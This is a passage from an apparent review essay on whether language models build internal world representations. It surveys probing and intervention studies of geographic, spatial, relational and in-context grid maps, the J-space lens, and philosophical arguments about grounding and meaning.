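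One of Barenholtz's own results suggests that this understates the map in Llama-2. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained new probes on the remainder. Within countries, their predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53, higher than before the removal. The correlations probably rose because ordinary probes concentrate on separating countries, where the largest errors are, and so miss some local detail. Removing the part that GloVe could also predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of Llama-2's information about position within a country therefore cannot be linearly predicted from those averaged word vectors, although article vectors might account for more of it.

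When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every source did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This test is harder than leaving out one country, whose neighbours remain in the training data. It also requires the probe to extrapolate, so a correct internal map could fail it if the map's coordinates curve at the edges. When Barenholtz left out long periods of history, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the fixed vectors scored below zero. The language models thus have a small advantage on dates that depends on more than recognising a familiar century.

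The largest language model in these comparisons has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes were more accurate on larger models, so current systems may have more detailed maps. Measuring how much they add would require running the same baseline on them.

Barenholtz also applied the baseline to emotions. An earlier study had tried to rule out simple word associations by using stories that never name the emotion a character feels. On similar stories, averaged word vectors identified which of twelve emotions the character felt 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one. Other experiments therefore can't rule out word associations just by removing a property's name from a text, because the words that usually accompany it remain.

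### Scenes and relationships described in a prompt

Co-occurrence statistics are less likely to explain a model's results when the prompt describes an invented arrangement of objects. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations, to find out whether the model represents these relations as directions in a three-dimensional space. If it does, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and the direction for "above and right" should be the sum of those for "above" and "right".

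Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but the sums matched well only after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions. For the diagonal relations in two dimensions, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the model's own direction was 0.99 in the reduced space and 0.40 in the full one. The spatial structure is therefore at most a small part of what the activations contain, and high similarities are easier to obtain in so few dimensions.

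They also changed the activation at the final token by adding a vector for one direction, then asked the model where the object was. The table shows how often the model named that direction.

| Added direction | Matching answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Overall, 74.3% of the answers matched. Tehenan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses its spatial representation. But the descriptions contain the words "above" and "left", and an answer counts as correct if it contains the right word. Adding a direction that only makes the word "above" more likely would produce the same result. A more convincing test would use a question whose answer follows from the new position, such as which object would get wet if the cup leaked.

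In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested 11 open models on family trees, age comparisons and other relationships. Their prompts state two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and the model has to infer a third, that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. Models above about 10 billion parameters could make the inferences, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Such strings have no useful associations, so the models could not get the answers from word statistics about the particular names.

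In their main experiment, they ran the model on a second family, in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then copied the activations for the first mention of "Eve" into the first family, replacing those for the first "Beth". If the activations recorded "Eve, whose mother is Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother. It treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother instead. The activations therefore seem to combine two separable parts:

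activation ≈ part for the name + part for the role in the family

This resembles Feng and Steinhardt's binding identifiers, except that the second part here reflects a person's place in a whole structure. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns in every type of relationship they tested, as long as the model could do the task.

They also asked whether the models arrange people or things in one overall map. Such a map would suit age comparisons, because one number per person would be enough to answer every question. But the models mostly stored separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, much as the models in the boxes task collected facts about a box only when asked. A system can therefore answer questions about a map correctly without having built the map in advance.

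### Probable, impossible and inconceivable events

Knowledge of the actual world includes what can happen in it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how language models represent four categories of event:

| Category | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | Possible and common |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | Possible but uncommon |
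| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | Breaks a law of nature |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | Makes no sense in any world |

The simplest way to get a language model's judgment is to compare the probabilities it gives to sentences. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that every model it tested gave, on average, the lowest probabilities to inconceivable sentences, followed by impossible, improbable and probable ones. But averages can be in the right order even if many individual comparisons are wrong, and a sentence's probability also depends on factors such as how common its words are.

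Lepori and colleagues looked for a more reliable signal in the models' activations. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the activations at the final full stop. They classified new sentence pairs by checking which sentence's activations lay farther along that direction.

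They tested these directions on three other datasets, where sentences belonged to the categories for different reasons than in the original dataset. For example, the original impossible events broke laws of physics, while one of the new datasets included a baby about to be born with two wings. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified pairs at least as well as sentence probabilities did for every combination of categories in these datasets. The directions worked less well in smaller models.

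One dataset is particularly useful against the co-occurrence objection because it contains pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which use the same words in a different order. Both sentences in a pair have the same average word vector, so Barenholtz's baseline could do no better than chance on them. The directions still outperformed sentence probabilities on deliberately difficult pairs of this kind. However, a model could still use simpler statistics that depend on word order, since "teacher bought" is surely a more common phrase than "laptop bought".

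The distinctions also appeared in a consistent order as models got larger, as training progressed and from one layer to the next. The directions first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. *Shades of Zero* likewise found that sentence probabilities separated improbable from impossible events late in training. Young children also have trouble with this distinction.

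Lepori and colleagues then compared the models with people, who often disagree about the category of an event. The researchers positioned each sentence by how far it lay along each direction. Sentences in the same category formed clusters, and people disagreed more about those that fell between clusters. The directions came from experts' labels, which don't record this disagreement, so the information about borderline cases must have come from the models. Some directions also corresponded to people's ratings of how likely an event was, or how easily they could picture it.

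Lepori and colleagues say their evidence that the directions affect what a model writes is preliminary. Even if a model uses them, recognising that nobody can bake a cake in a freezer is easier than working out what would happen to the batter.

### True and false statements

A plausible statement can still be false. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reported linear structure in how language models represent true and false statements. Other researchers had already trained probes to tell the two apart. A direction in a model's representations that tracked truth in general would matter because it would apply to any fact the model knows.

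As with other properties, though, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies truth. For example, a probe trained on statements such as "Marseille is in France" and "Marseille is in Kenya" could succeed by detecting whether the city and the country are associated. It would then also classify "Marseille is not in France" as true.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found this sort of failure in two earlier methods, whose probes worked on ordinary statements but did badly on negated ones. Barenholtz cites their work as evidence that truth probes fail to generalise in basic ways. Their results do not directly refute Marks and Tegmark, whose method they did not test, but they show that high accuracy on one set of true and false statements is not enough to identify a representation of truth.

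## Worlds defined in the prompt: representations that are present but not used

A language model can learn where Marseille is from its training text, but it cannot learn a layout invented for a single prompt that way. In the experiments below, researchers randomly assign familiar words to positions on a new grid or ring, then show the model only which words are next to each other. Unlike the stories about beakers and boxes, these prompts never state the layout directly. If the layout appears in the activations, the model must have inferred it from the prompt, and researchers can then test whether the model uses it.

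### One grid, two tasks

Suppose a researcher arranges nine words like this:

```
apple   river   chair
cloud   spoon   tiger
piano   bread   stone
```

The model does not see the grid. It sees a random walk, which moves to a neighbouring word at each step:

apple, river, spoon, cloud, piano, bread, stone, tiger, chair, river, apple, cloud, spoon, tiger, spoon, bread, spoon

This walk uses all twelve links between neighbours at least once. The researcher can follow it with either of two tasks:

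| Task | What the model gets after the walk | Correct answer | What it must encode | What it must then compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Nothing, or a request to continue | river, cloud, tiger or bread | The neighbours of "spoon" | Nothing more, since any neighbour will do |
| Adaptive world modelling | apple → piano, river → bread, chair → ? | stone | How all the words are arranged | The move that both examples share, and where it leads from "chair" |

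The second task defines the move by examples because "two steps down" would be ambiguous. The walk doesn't show the grid's orientation, since a rotated grid allows the same walks. The task is easy with coordinates. "Apple" is in row 1, column 1 and "piano" is in row 3, column 1, so the rule adds two to the row and takes "chair" to "stone".

A model could do the next-word task without a map by looking up earlier appearances of "spoon" and repeating a word that followed it, here "cloud", "tiger" or "bread". Transformers have attention heads, called *induction heads*, that copy in this way. Copying fails on the second task, because "stone" never appears beside "chair".

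### Activations that mirror the layout

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave such walks to Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With a long enough walk on a 4×4 grid, the plot looked like a grid. On a ring that put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two words' averages were still close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite at layer 26.

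To measure the match, they used *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the activations of linked words. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs makes it easier to compare:

energy = Σ(linked pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ(all pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

If the activations of the nine words above were their coordinates, the squared distances would add up to 12 across the twelve links and 108 across all 36 pairs, for an energy of 0.11. Placing the words at random would give 0.33 on average. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's next-word accuracy began to rise quickly.

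A layout defined in the prompt doesn't always replace what the model learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two strongest directions in the model's representations still showed the normal weekly cycle, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned to predict valid neighbours on the scrambled ring.

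Researchers disagree about whether the model needs the map for those predictions. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 analysis in which Arditi identified induction heads in the same model and argued that copying fully explains its performance. The paper's own experiments mixed walks from a grid and a ring in one prompt. When the two layouts used the same 16 words in equal proportion, both layouts appeared in the activations, in separate sets of directions. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations at the final token of a ring prompt moved the model's predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect.

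Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and infers the structure, but their evidence for inference is suggestive at best. Their largest effects came from patching the final token's activation at late layers, where it may already contain the finished prediction. The steering direction also worked much less well for links that were not in the prompt, which the model could not have copied.

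*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) attributes the map to a built-in bias of language models towards "low-frequency" representations, which change gradually from one linked word to the next. If so, the map would form from the walk whether or not a later task required it.

### Open models that encode the layout and fail the task

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use these maps. They call a representation *inert* in a given context if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response. They used three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. The words lay on 4×4 or 5×5 grids, or on lines of 16 or 25. All four models came to encode the layouts, though in some cases the encoding became less accurate again as the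 prompt grew longer.

The next-word task had two versions. In one, the walk began the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. The models reliably chose a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, even with longer walks. Their activations matched the layout about equally well in both versions, and if anything slightly better in the second.

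An induction head would produce this pattern, because it works only when the current word is the last one in the text. The result therefore adds to the suspicion that the models rely on copying to continue the walk correctly.

The models had little success at adaptive world modelling when the rule covered two steps, and copying cannot explain the success they did have. The table compares their results on the 4×4 grid, where they did best, with two ways of guessing.

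| Method on the 4×4 grid | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Open models, layout inferred from the walk, one or two steps | about 40% |
| Guessing any neighbour seen in the walk, one step | 33.3% |
| Guessing among the words that the prompt has not ruled out, two steps | 33.3% |
| Open models, layout stated as coordinates, one or two steps | over 75% for some |

The second guess works because the six examples use twelve of the sixteen words and the question uses another, which leaves three. An accuracy of 40% is therefore barely better than guessing. On the lines, where most words have only two neighbours, guessing a neighbour is 52% to 53% accurate for the one-step rule.

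The last row shows that the models could often learn the rule when they didn't have to infer the layout. Lepori and colleagues also found that the words' activations matched the layout less well in the rule examples than in the walk, as if the map had not carried over to where it was needed.

They did not alter any activations, so they infer from the models' failures that the maps are inert. But the models would also fail if the maps were too blurred to use, since activations can reflect the overall shape of a grid without distinguishing "stone" from "tiger". The network trained on Manhattan routes had a related problem. Its map was accurate, but it made illegal turns when it lost track of its position.

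### Reasoning models

Lepori and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can write out reasoning before they answer. Some of these models had success with the one-step and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy "entirely collapses" on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates, so learning the rule was not the obstacle.

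When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. This was a lenient test because they did not have to say where any word was on the grid. Telling the frontier models the size of the grid and the nature of the rule improved their answers but did not make them perfect.

Restricting written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse on both tasks, but turning it off sometimes made Flash much better. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its activations instead of faulty written steps. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

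### What worked examples change

The prompts in most of these tests contained one walk and one set of rule examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, rule examples and correct answer, with the words in new positions, so the model could not copy an answer from one to the next. Lepori and colleagues had tried three sets of examples that all used the same word positions, and performance stayed poor.

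The new study used a two-step rule and fruit names on five layouts, three of them rectangular grids. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested. It improved even when the demonstrations used differently shaped layouts from the question. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Terra, exceeded 80% with 32 demonstrations, although its instructions and settings prevented it from writing out any reasoning.

Much of the improvement comes from ruling out words. In the nine-word grid, a model that has learned not to repeat a word can rule out "apple", "piano", "river", "bread" and "chair", which leaves it a one in four chance of guessing "stone". To measure this effect, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which removes the information about which words are neighbours. Three open Qwen3 models did nearly as well with the shuffled walk as with the real one. The closed models, including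 GPT-6.1-Terra, did clearly worse with the shuffled walk, so they must have used the order of the words.

The open models' activations showed what the demonstrations changed inside. The probe worked like Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, except that it predicted whether words u and v were linked, not how many links separated them. It gave each word a point z in two dimensions (four for a layout that wraps around at the edges):

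P(linked) = σ(β − ‖z(u) − z(v)‖²)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a threshold learned in training. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen linked pair as more likely to be linked than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so guessing would score 0.5. For the 4×4 grid in Qwen3-4B, the probe scored 0.78 at layer 20 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The demonstrations evidently did not improve the map, which was fairly rough in both cases.

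The demonstrations changed which directions encoded the map. At the model's last layer, the directions that encoded it without demonstrations overlapped little with those that encoded it with 16 demonstrations (0.19, where 1 would mean identical directions). Matsutani and colleagues propose that this change makes the map easier for later computations to read.

To test this, they removed the map from the activations of the words in the final walk, using 20 rounds of the procedure that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT, and compared the damage with that from equally large random removals. For Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid, the log probability of the correct answer fell by these amounts:

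| Removed from the activations | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| The map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the map did less harm than removing random directions when the prompt had no demonstrations, as one would expect if the model did not use the map, but more harm when the prompt had 16. Across three Qwen3 models and five layouts, adding the demonstrations always increased the effect of removing the map relative to that of removing random directions, and the increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 comparisons.

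However, most of that shift comes from the bottom row. Random removal did less damage with demonstrations in all 15 comparisons, while removing the map did more damage in only eight. The demonstrations may have made the models more robust to interference in general. Random directions are still the right comparison, but the results support a modest increase in the use of the map, not a switch from unused to used. The removal was also incomplete, since new probes could still partly recover the map.

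The strongest behavioural evidence also comes from different models than the interventions do. The closed models clearly used the walk, but nobody outside the companies can edit their activations. In the Qwen3 models, which researchers can edit, elimination accounts for most of the gain.

GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent model, could use a layout from its prompt after enough demonstrations, so failure with a single walk doesn't show that a model is unable to do so. The earlier finding that models often encode a layout but don't use it without such help still holds, and Matsutani and colleagues reproduced it. They also report gains from demonstrations on web tasks, visual puzzles and Othello moves. They did no interventions on these tasks, so the gains could have other causes, such as learning what a good answer looks like.

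### Which tasks can use a representation

In these experiments, the same model can use a layout in one setting but not in another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) looks for a general difference between information that a model merely holds and information it can report and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once.

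The method, called the *Jacobian lens*, starts from a calculation of how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ and token t would change the final-layer activation at that token or a later one, t′. The researchers average this effect over many positions and 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

J, combined with the matrix that turns final activations into word scores, gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to say "spider" now or later. The *J-space* part of an activation is its best approximation using only a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. This part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

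To test whether the model reasons with this part, Gurnee and colleagues gave it prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers. When they replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5.

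The researchers also built representations of these unspoken steps without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing. They then split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, although it made up only about 10% to 15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space components fixed.

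The clearest evidence about usable information comes from tasks that all depend on the same fact. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read the question:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
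| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. The pattern was nearly the same across eight passages. A probe that found "Spanish" while the model continued the passage would be reading a representation that the model did not use for that task, even though it was plainly using the fact in some other form.

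A model can also use a fact that is not in the J-space. In another test, the model continued text whose lines broke at a regular width. It broke its own lines at about the right place although no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the numbers in the J-space did not affect the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, the count appeared in the J-space, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65.

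### Objections and replication

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so these directions control what the model reports partly by definition. This objection is weaker for the Spanish example, where one kind of swap changes some answers and leaves others alone. The swaps also often failed. In a test of whether one concept could serve many questions, they worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They did worst on number words, which the model may process outside the J-space or represent in directions the lens does not capture.

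Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts. One response is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience. The Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions, so their commentary was part of the study's review rather than an independent test. In the study, the team takes no position on subjective experience.

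Replication has begun on a small scale. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one open model, and Neuronpedia offers lens readouts for several. However, the main intervention results come from Claude models whose weights are not public.

The study does not test layouts inferred from random walks, so it does not show whether the maps go unused because they lie outside the J-space. The basic lens is also poorly suited to testing this, because it detects concepts that a single token can name, and no token means "the bottom right corner of this particular grid".

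## Whether these states represent the world or only text about it

Suppose a model's activations place Marseille south of Lille, and the model uses them to answer questions about the two cities. The activations might represent where the cities are, or only how people write about them. If they represent only the writing, they could be accurate about the text without being either true or false of France. Philosophers disagree about which description is right, partly because they disagree about what makes something a representation.

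### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Williams (2025) retells their best-known example in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders with the kind of reply the other would have sent. A reply about coconuts may satisfy the islander, but the octopus has no way to connect the signal with coconuts.

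Bender and Koller made a claim about meaning and also predicted that such a system's replies would eventually diverge from those of someone who knows what the words refer to. Othello-GPT was in much the same position as the octopus, since it received only the names of squares, yet it came to encode a board that no transcript shows. A model trained only on form can therefore learn more than patterns of form, at least in a game where the moves determine the position. This result does not settle whether the encoded board means anything.

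In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) respond to the octopus thought experiment with one of their own. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "coconut" to the look and feel of coconuts, but it would still learn only by predicting recordings. Adding pictures and sound to the training data therefore does not solve the grounding problem by itself.

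### How text might connect a model to the world

Text reflects the structure of the world because people write about the world they live in. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that narratives tend to follow the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The geography that Karkada and colleagues derived from word counts is a more precise example. This explains how a model could get information about the world from text alone, but not how it could represent the world. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but nobody thinks the tree has beliefs about rainfall. The information in text is also indirect. Williams notes that people often write about absent, past or fictional things, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

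Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead locate meaning partly in how concepts relate to one another, and a model could learn many of those relations from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. The earlier circle of seasons shows the difficulty. Rotating it halfway swaps winter with summer and spring with autumn but leaves every dot product unchanged, so the relations among the four vectors cannot determine which one stands for winter. Adding "ski" and "beach" removes the symmetry, but only by relating the seasons to more words.

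Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meanings of "and" and "or" may consist entirely of relations. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) goes much further and treats truth and reference as parts of linguistic practice that need no link to anything outside it. On that view, the octopus has everything meaning requires, but accepting the view also means giving up the question of whether a model's states match the world.

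Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen appeal instead to a model's links with a speech community. Their reply builds on a point by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* recounts. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, because other speakers connect the name to him. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people refer to enriched uranium in a similar way, since few have been near any.

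This is a good reply to the claim that a model's words cannot refer to anything the model has not encountered, but it is weaker evidence that the model's activations represent the world. A photocopy of a letter about Einstein also refers to Einstein, though nothing inside the photocopier represents him. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, argue that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from human text in roughly this way. They find it harder to explain cases where a model coins a new name for a new thing, because no human has used the name before and so there is no meaning to inherit.

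### What a representation requires besides correlation

Jacqueline Harding's 2023 paper *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns philosophical requirements into conditions that researchers can test. An internal state represents a property only if:

- it carries information about the property
- the rest of the system uses that information
- it can misrepresent, meaning that it can be wrong about the property

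The last condition rules out cases like smoke. Smoke carries information about fire, and a person may use it to find one, but when the smoke comes from a stage machine, only the person is mistaken.

The edited disc in Othello-GPT is a good test case. Probes showed that the activations carry information about the disc, and the edits showed that the network uses that information. The edited state seems to be wrong, since it corresponds to a white disc in a game where that disc is black, and it leads the network to predict illegal moves.

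The edited state could be correctly representing a different board, so calling it wrong requires a standard for what it is supposed to match. Harding lets the experimenter stipulate the system's task, which here would be predicting legal moves for the game in the transcript. By that standard, the disc meets all three conditions. Philosophers who want content to be independent of any interpreter need to find the standard in the system or its history.

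The Othello evidence has a further limitation. A program generated most of the training games at random, and the "world" behind them is an abstract board position that the moves determine completely. One can therefore describe the same state as representing the board or as representing a complicated property of the transcript. For Marseille the two descriptions differ, because the city's location does not depend on what people write about it.

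### Sharing the structure of the target

On a structural account, a representation works like a map, in that the relations among its parts match the relations among the things it represents. The usual example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find short routes.

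Matching structure is not enough, because matches are everywhere. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in requiring the system to *exploit* the match, and divides this into two conditions:

1. *Causal sensitivity*: later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. If neurons varied slightly in colour, their hues might match something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to those differences.
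2. *Success relevance*: the system's success at its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the target. This excludes the asteroids, which have nothing to do with how well the frog does.

Williams cites a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick as possible evidence of causal sensitivity. They extracted the vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". But the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and Williams has to speculate that the model computes the offset between a country and its capital. The study therefore illustrates the kind of evidence needed more than it provides that evidence.

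Success relevance is harder to establish because the geography of the world and the statistics of text about it may have nearly the same structure. If a model's states match both, the match with geography could be a by-product of the match with text. Williams proposes testing cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the activations to match the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the common pairings instead, and see which change helps the model more.

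Yida Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023 on two small language models. They used a probe to find the directions for latitude and longitude, then moved the activations for city names towards or away from the correct coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. Gurnee and Tegmark's study of Llama-2 lacked this kind of intervention. However, Chen and colleagues did not test the rival structure in the text, and moving an activation the wrong way may disturb information other than location.

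The evidence from the taxi network has a similar gap. The network made fewer illegal moves when researchers supplied the correct position, so its success depends on how well its states match the streets. But the statistics of random walks through Manhattan come directly from the street map, so it is hard to make the states match the streets better without also making them match those statistics better.

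Williams concludes that training only on text does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world, and that whether any model does is still an open empirical question. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply informational and structural theories to similar findings and conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world.

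### What counts as success

Williams's test requires a measure of success, which depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most people have not yet heard. Without retraining, a model would still answer "Warsaw".

| If the model's task is to | "Warsaw" is |
|---|---|
| predict what people write | correct |
| give answers that human raters accept | correct, until the raters hear the news |
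| name the capital | wrong |

Williams chooses between such descriptions without relying on an interpreter by looking at which outcomes shaped the model's behaviour during training. This borrows the central idea of *teleosemantics*, a family of theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about. The function usually comes from the state's history. Frogs snap at small dark flying things because, in the past, those things were mostly flies and catching them provided food. The state that triggers the snap therefore represents flies, and it is wrong when the thing is a pellet.

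*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current language models have trouble meeting this requirement about history. It concludes that the activations of a model trained only to predict the next token represent co-occurrence statistics. It also concludes that fine-tuning then redirects these activations towards human beliefs, which people express in text and in their ratings of the model's outputs.

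### Does pre-training select for facts about text?

Williams notes that nothing in pre-training discourages a model from producing the most likely continuation of a sentence, even if that continuation is false. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly concludes that any implicit beliefs a language model has are about correlations between tokens.

But a model's internal states may track something other than the outcome that training rewards, if tracking it helps achieve that outcome. Natural selection favours frogs that reproduce, but a frog's internal states represent flies because detecting flies helped frogs get the food they needed. Similarly, training may have preserved Othello-GPT's record of the board because tracking the board helped it predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument only tentatively and consider it most plausible in formally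 constrained domains such as board games.

The phrase "co-occurrence statistics" can also mean two different things. If it means counts of which words appear near each other, it describes Othello-GPT poorly, because such counts do not determine the colour of a disc that has flipped several times. If it means every regularity in how a token depends on all the text before it, it describes any language model, but the board position is then one of those regularities. The ICML paper's claim is more convincing for place names, where simple counts already contain much of the geographic information.

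### Does fine-tuning select for human beliefs?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that this network scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when the raters judge factual accuracy, this training favours internal states that carry information about the facts. Williams agrees that false answers lose these comparisons because they are false.

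That is true only if the raters can recognise false answers. If every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra". The frog's history is different, since a pellet provides no food whatever the frog takes it for. The facts affect a rating only through the rater's beliefs, which supports the ICML paper's description. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects similarly that the selection history of language models gets its connection to the world from human raters.

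The reply that people learn this way too is weaker than it seems. A pupil gets marks for matching what her teacher believes, and we still say she has learned about Australia, not about her teacher. But she could already think about things in the world before she went to school, and whether the model can do so is the question in dispute.

A better counterexample is training that does not depend on anyone's opinion, as when developers reward models for writing programs that pass tests. In a blog post after the final version of their paper appeared in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose successful actions. The ICML paper's conclusion about human beliefs therefore fits training on human ratings much better than fine-tuning in general.

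Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that fine-tuning could matter so much because, he argues, it is a relatively marginal procedure and isn't why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have internal states that represent something, and a late stage of training can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it adds little to a model's abilities.

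### Functions without a history

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) keeps the idea that content depends on function but drops the requirement about history. It proposes that a system's function comes from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict text. Its components get their own functions by contributing to that one, whether or not anyone knows how they do it. For example, the Romans didn't know that tiny mineral plates made their concrete durable in seawater, but the plates still had the function of resisting fractures.

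This proposal avoids the problems about training and still allows for error, since a component malfunctions when it fails to carry the information the task requires. It also suits researchers who want to know why a system fails at its current task. However, it makes what a state represents depend partly on people's intentions, and the original problem was whether a model's states could be about the world independently of human interpreters. The same state might also represent a real city when someone asks for directions and nothing in particular when someone asks for a fairy tale.

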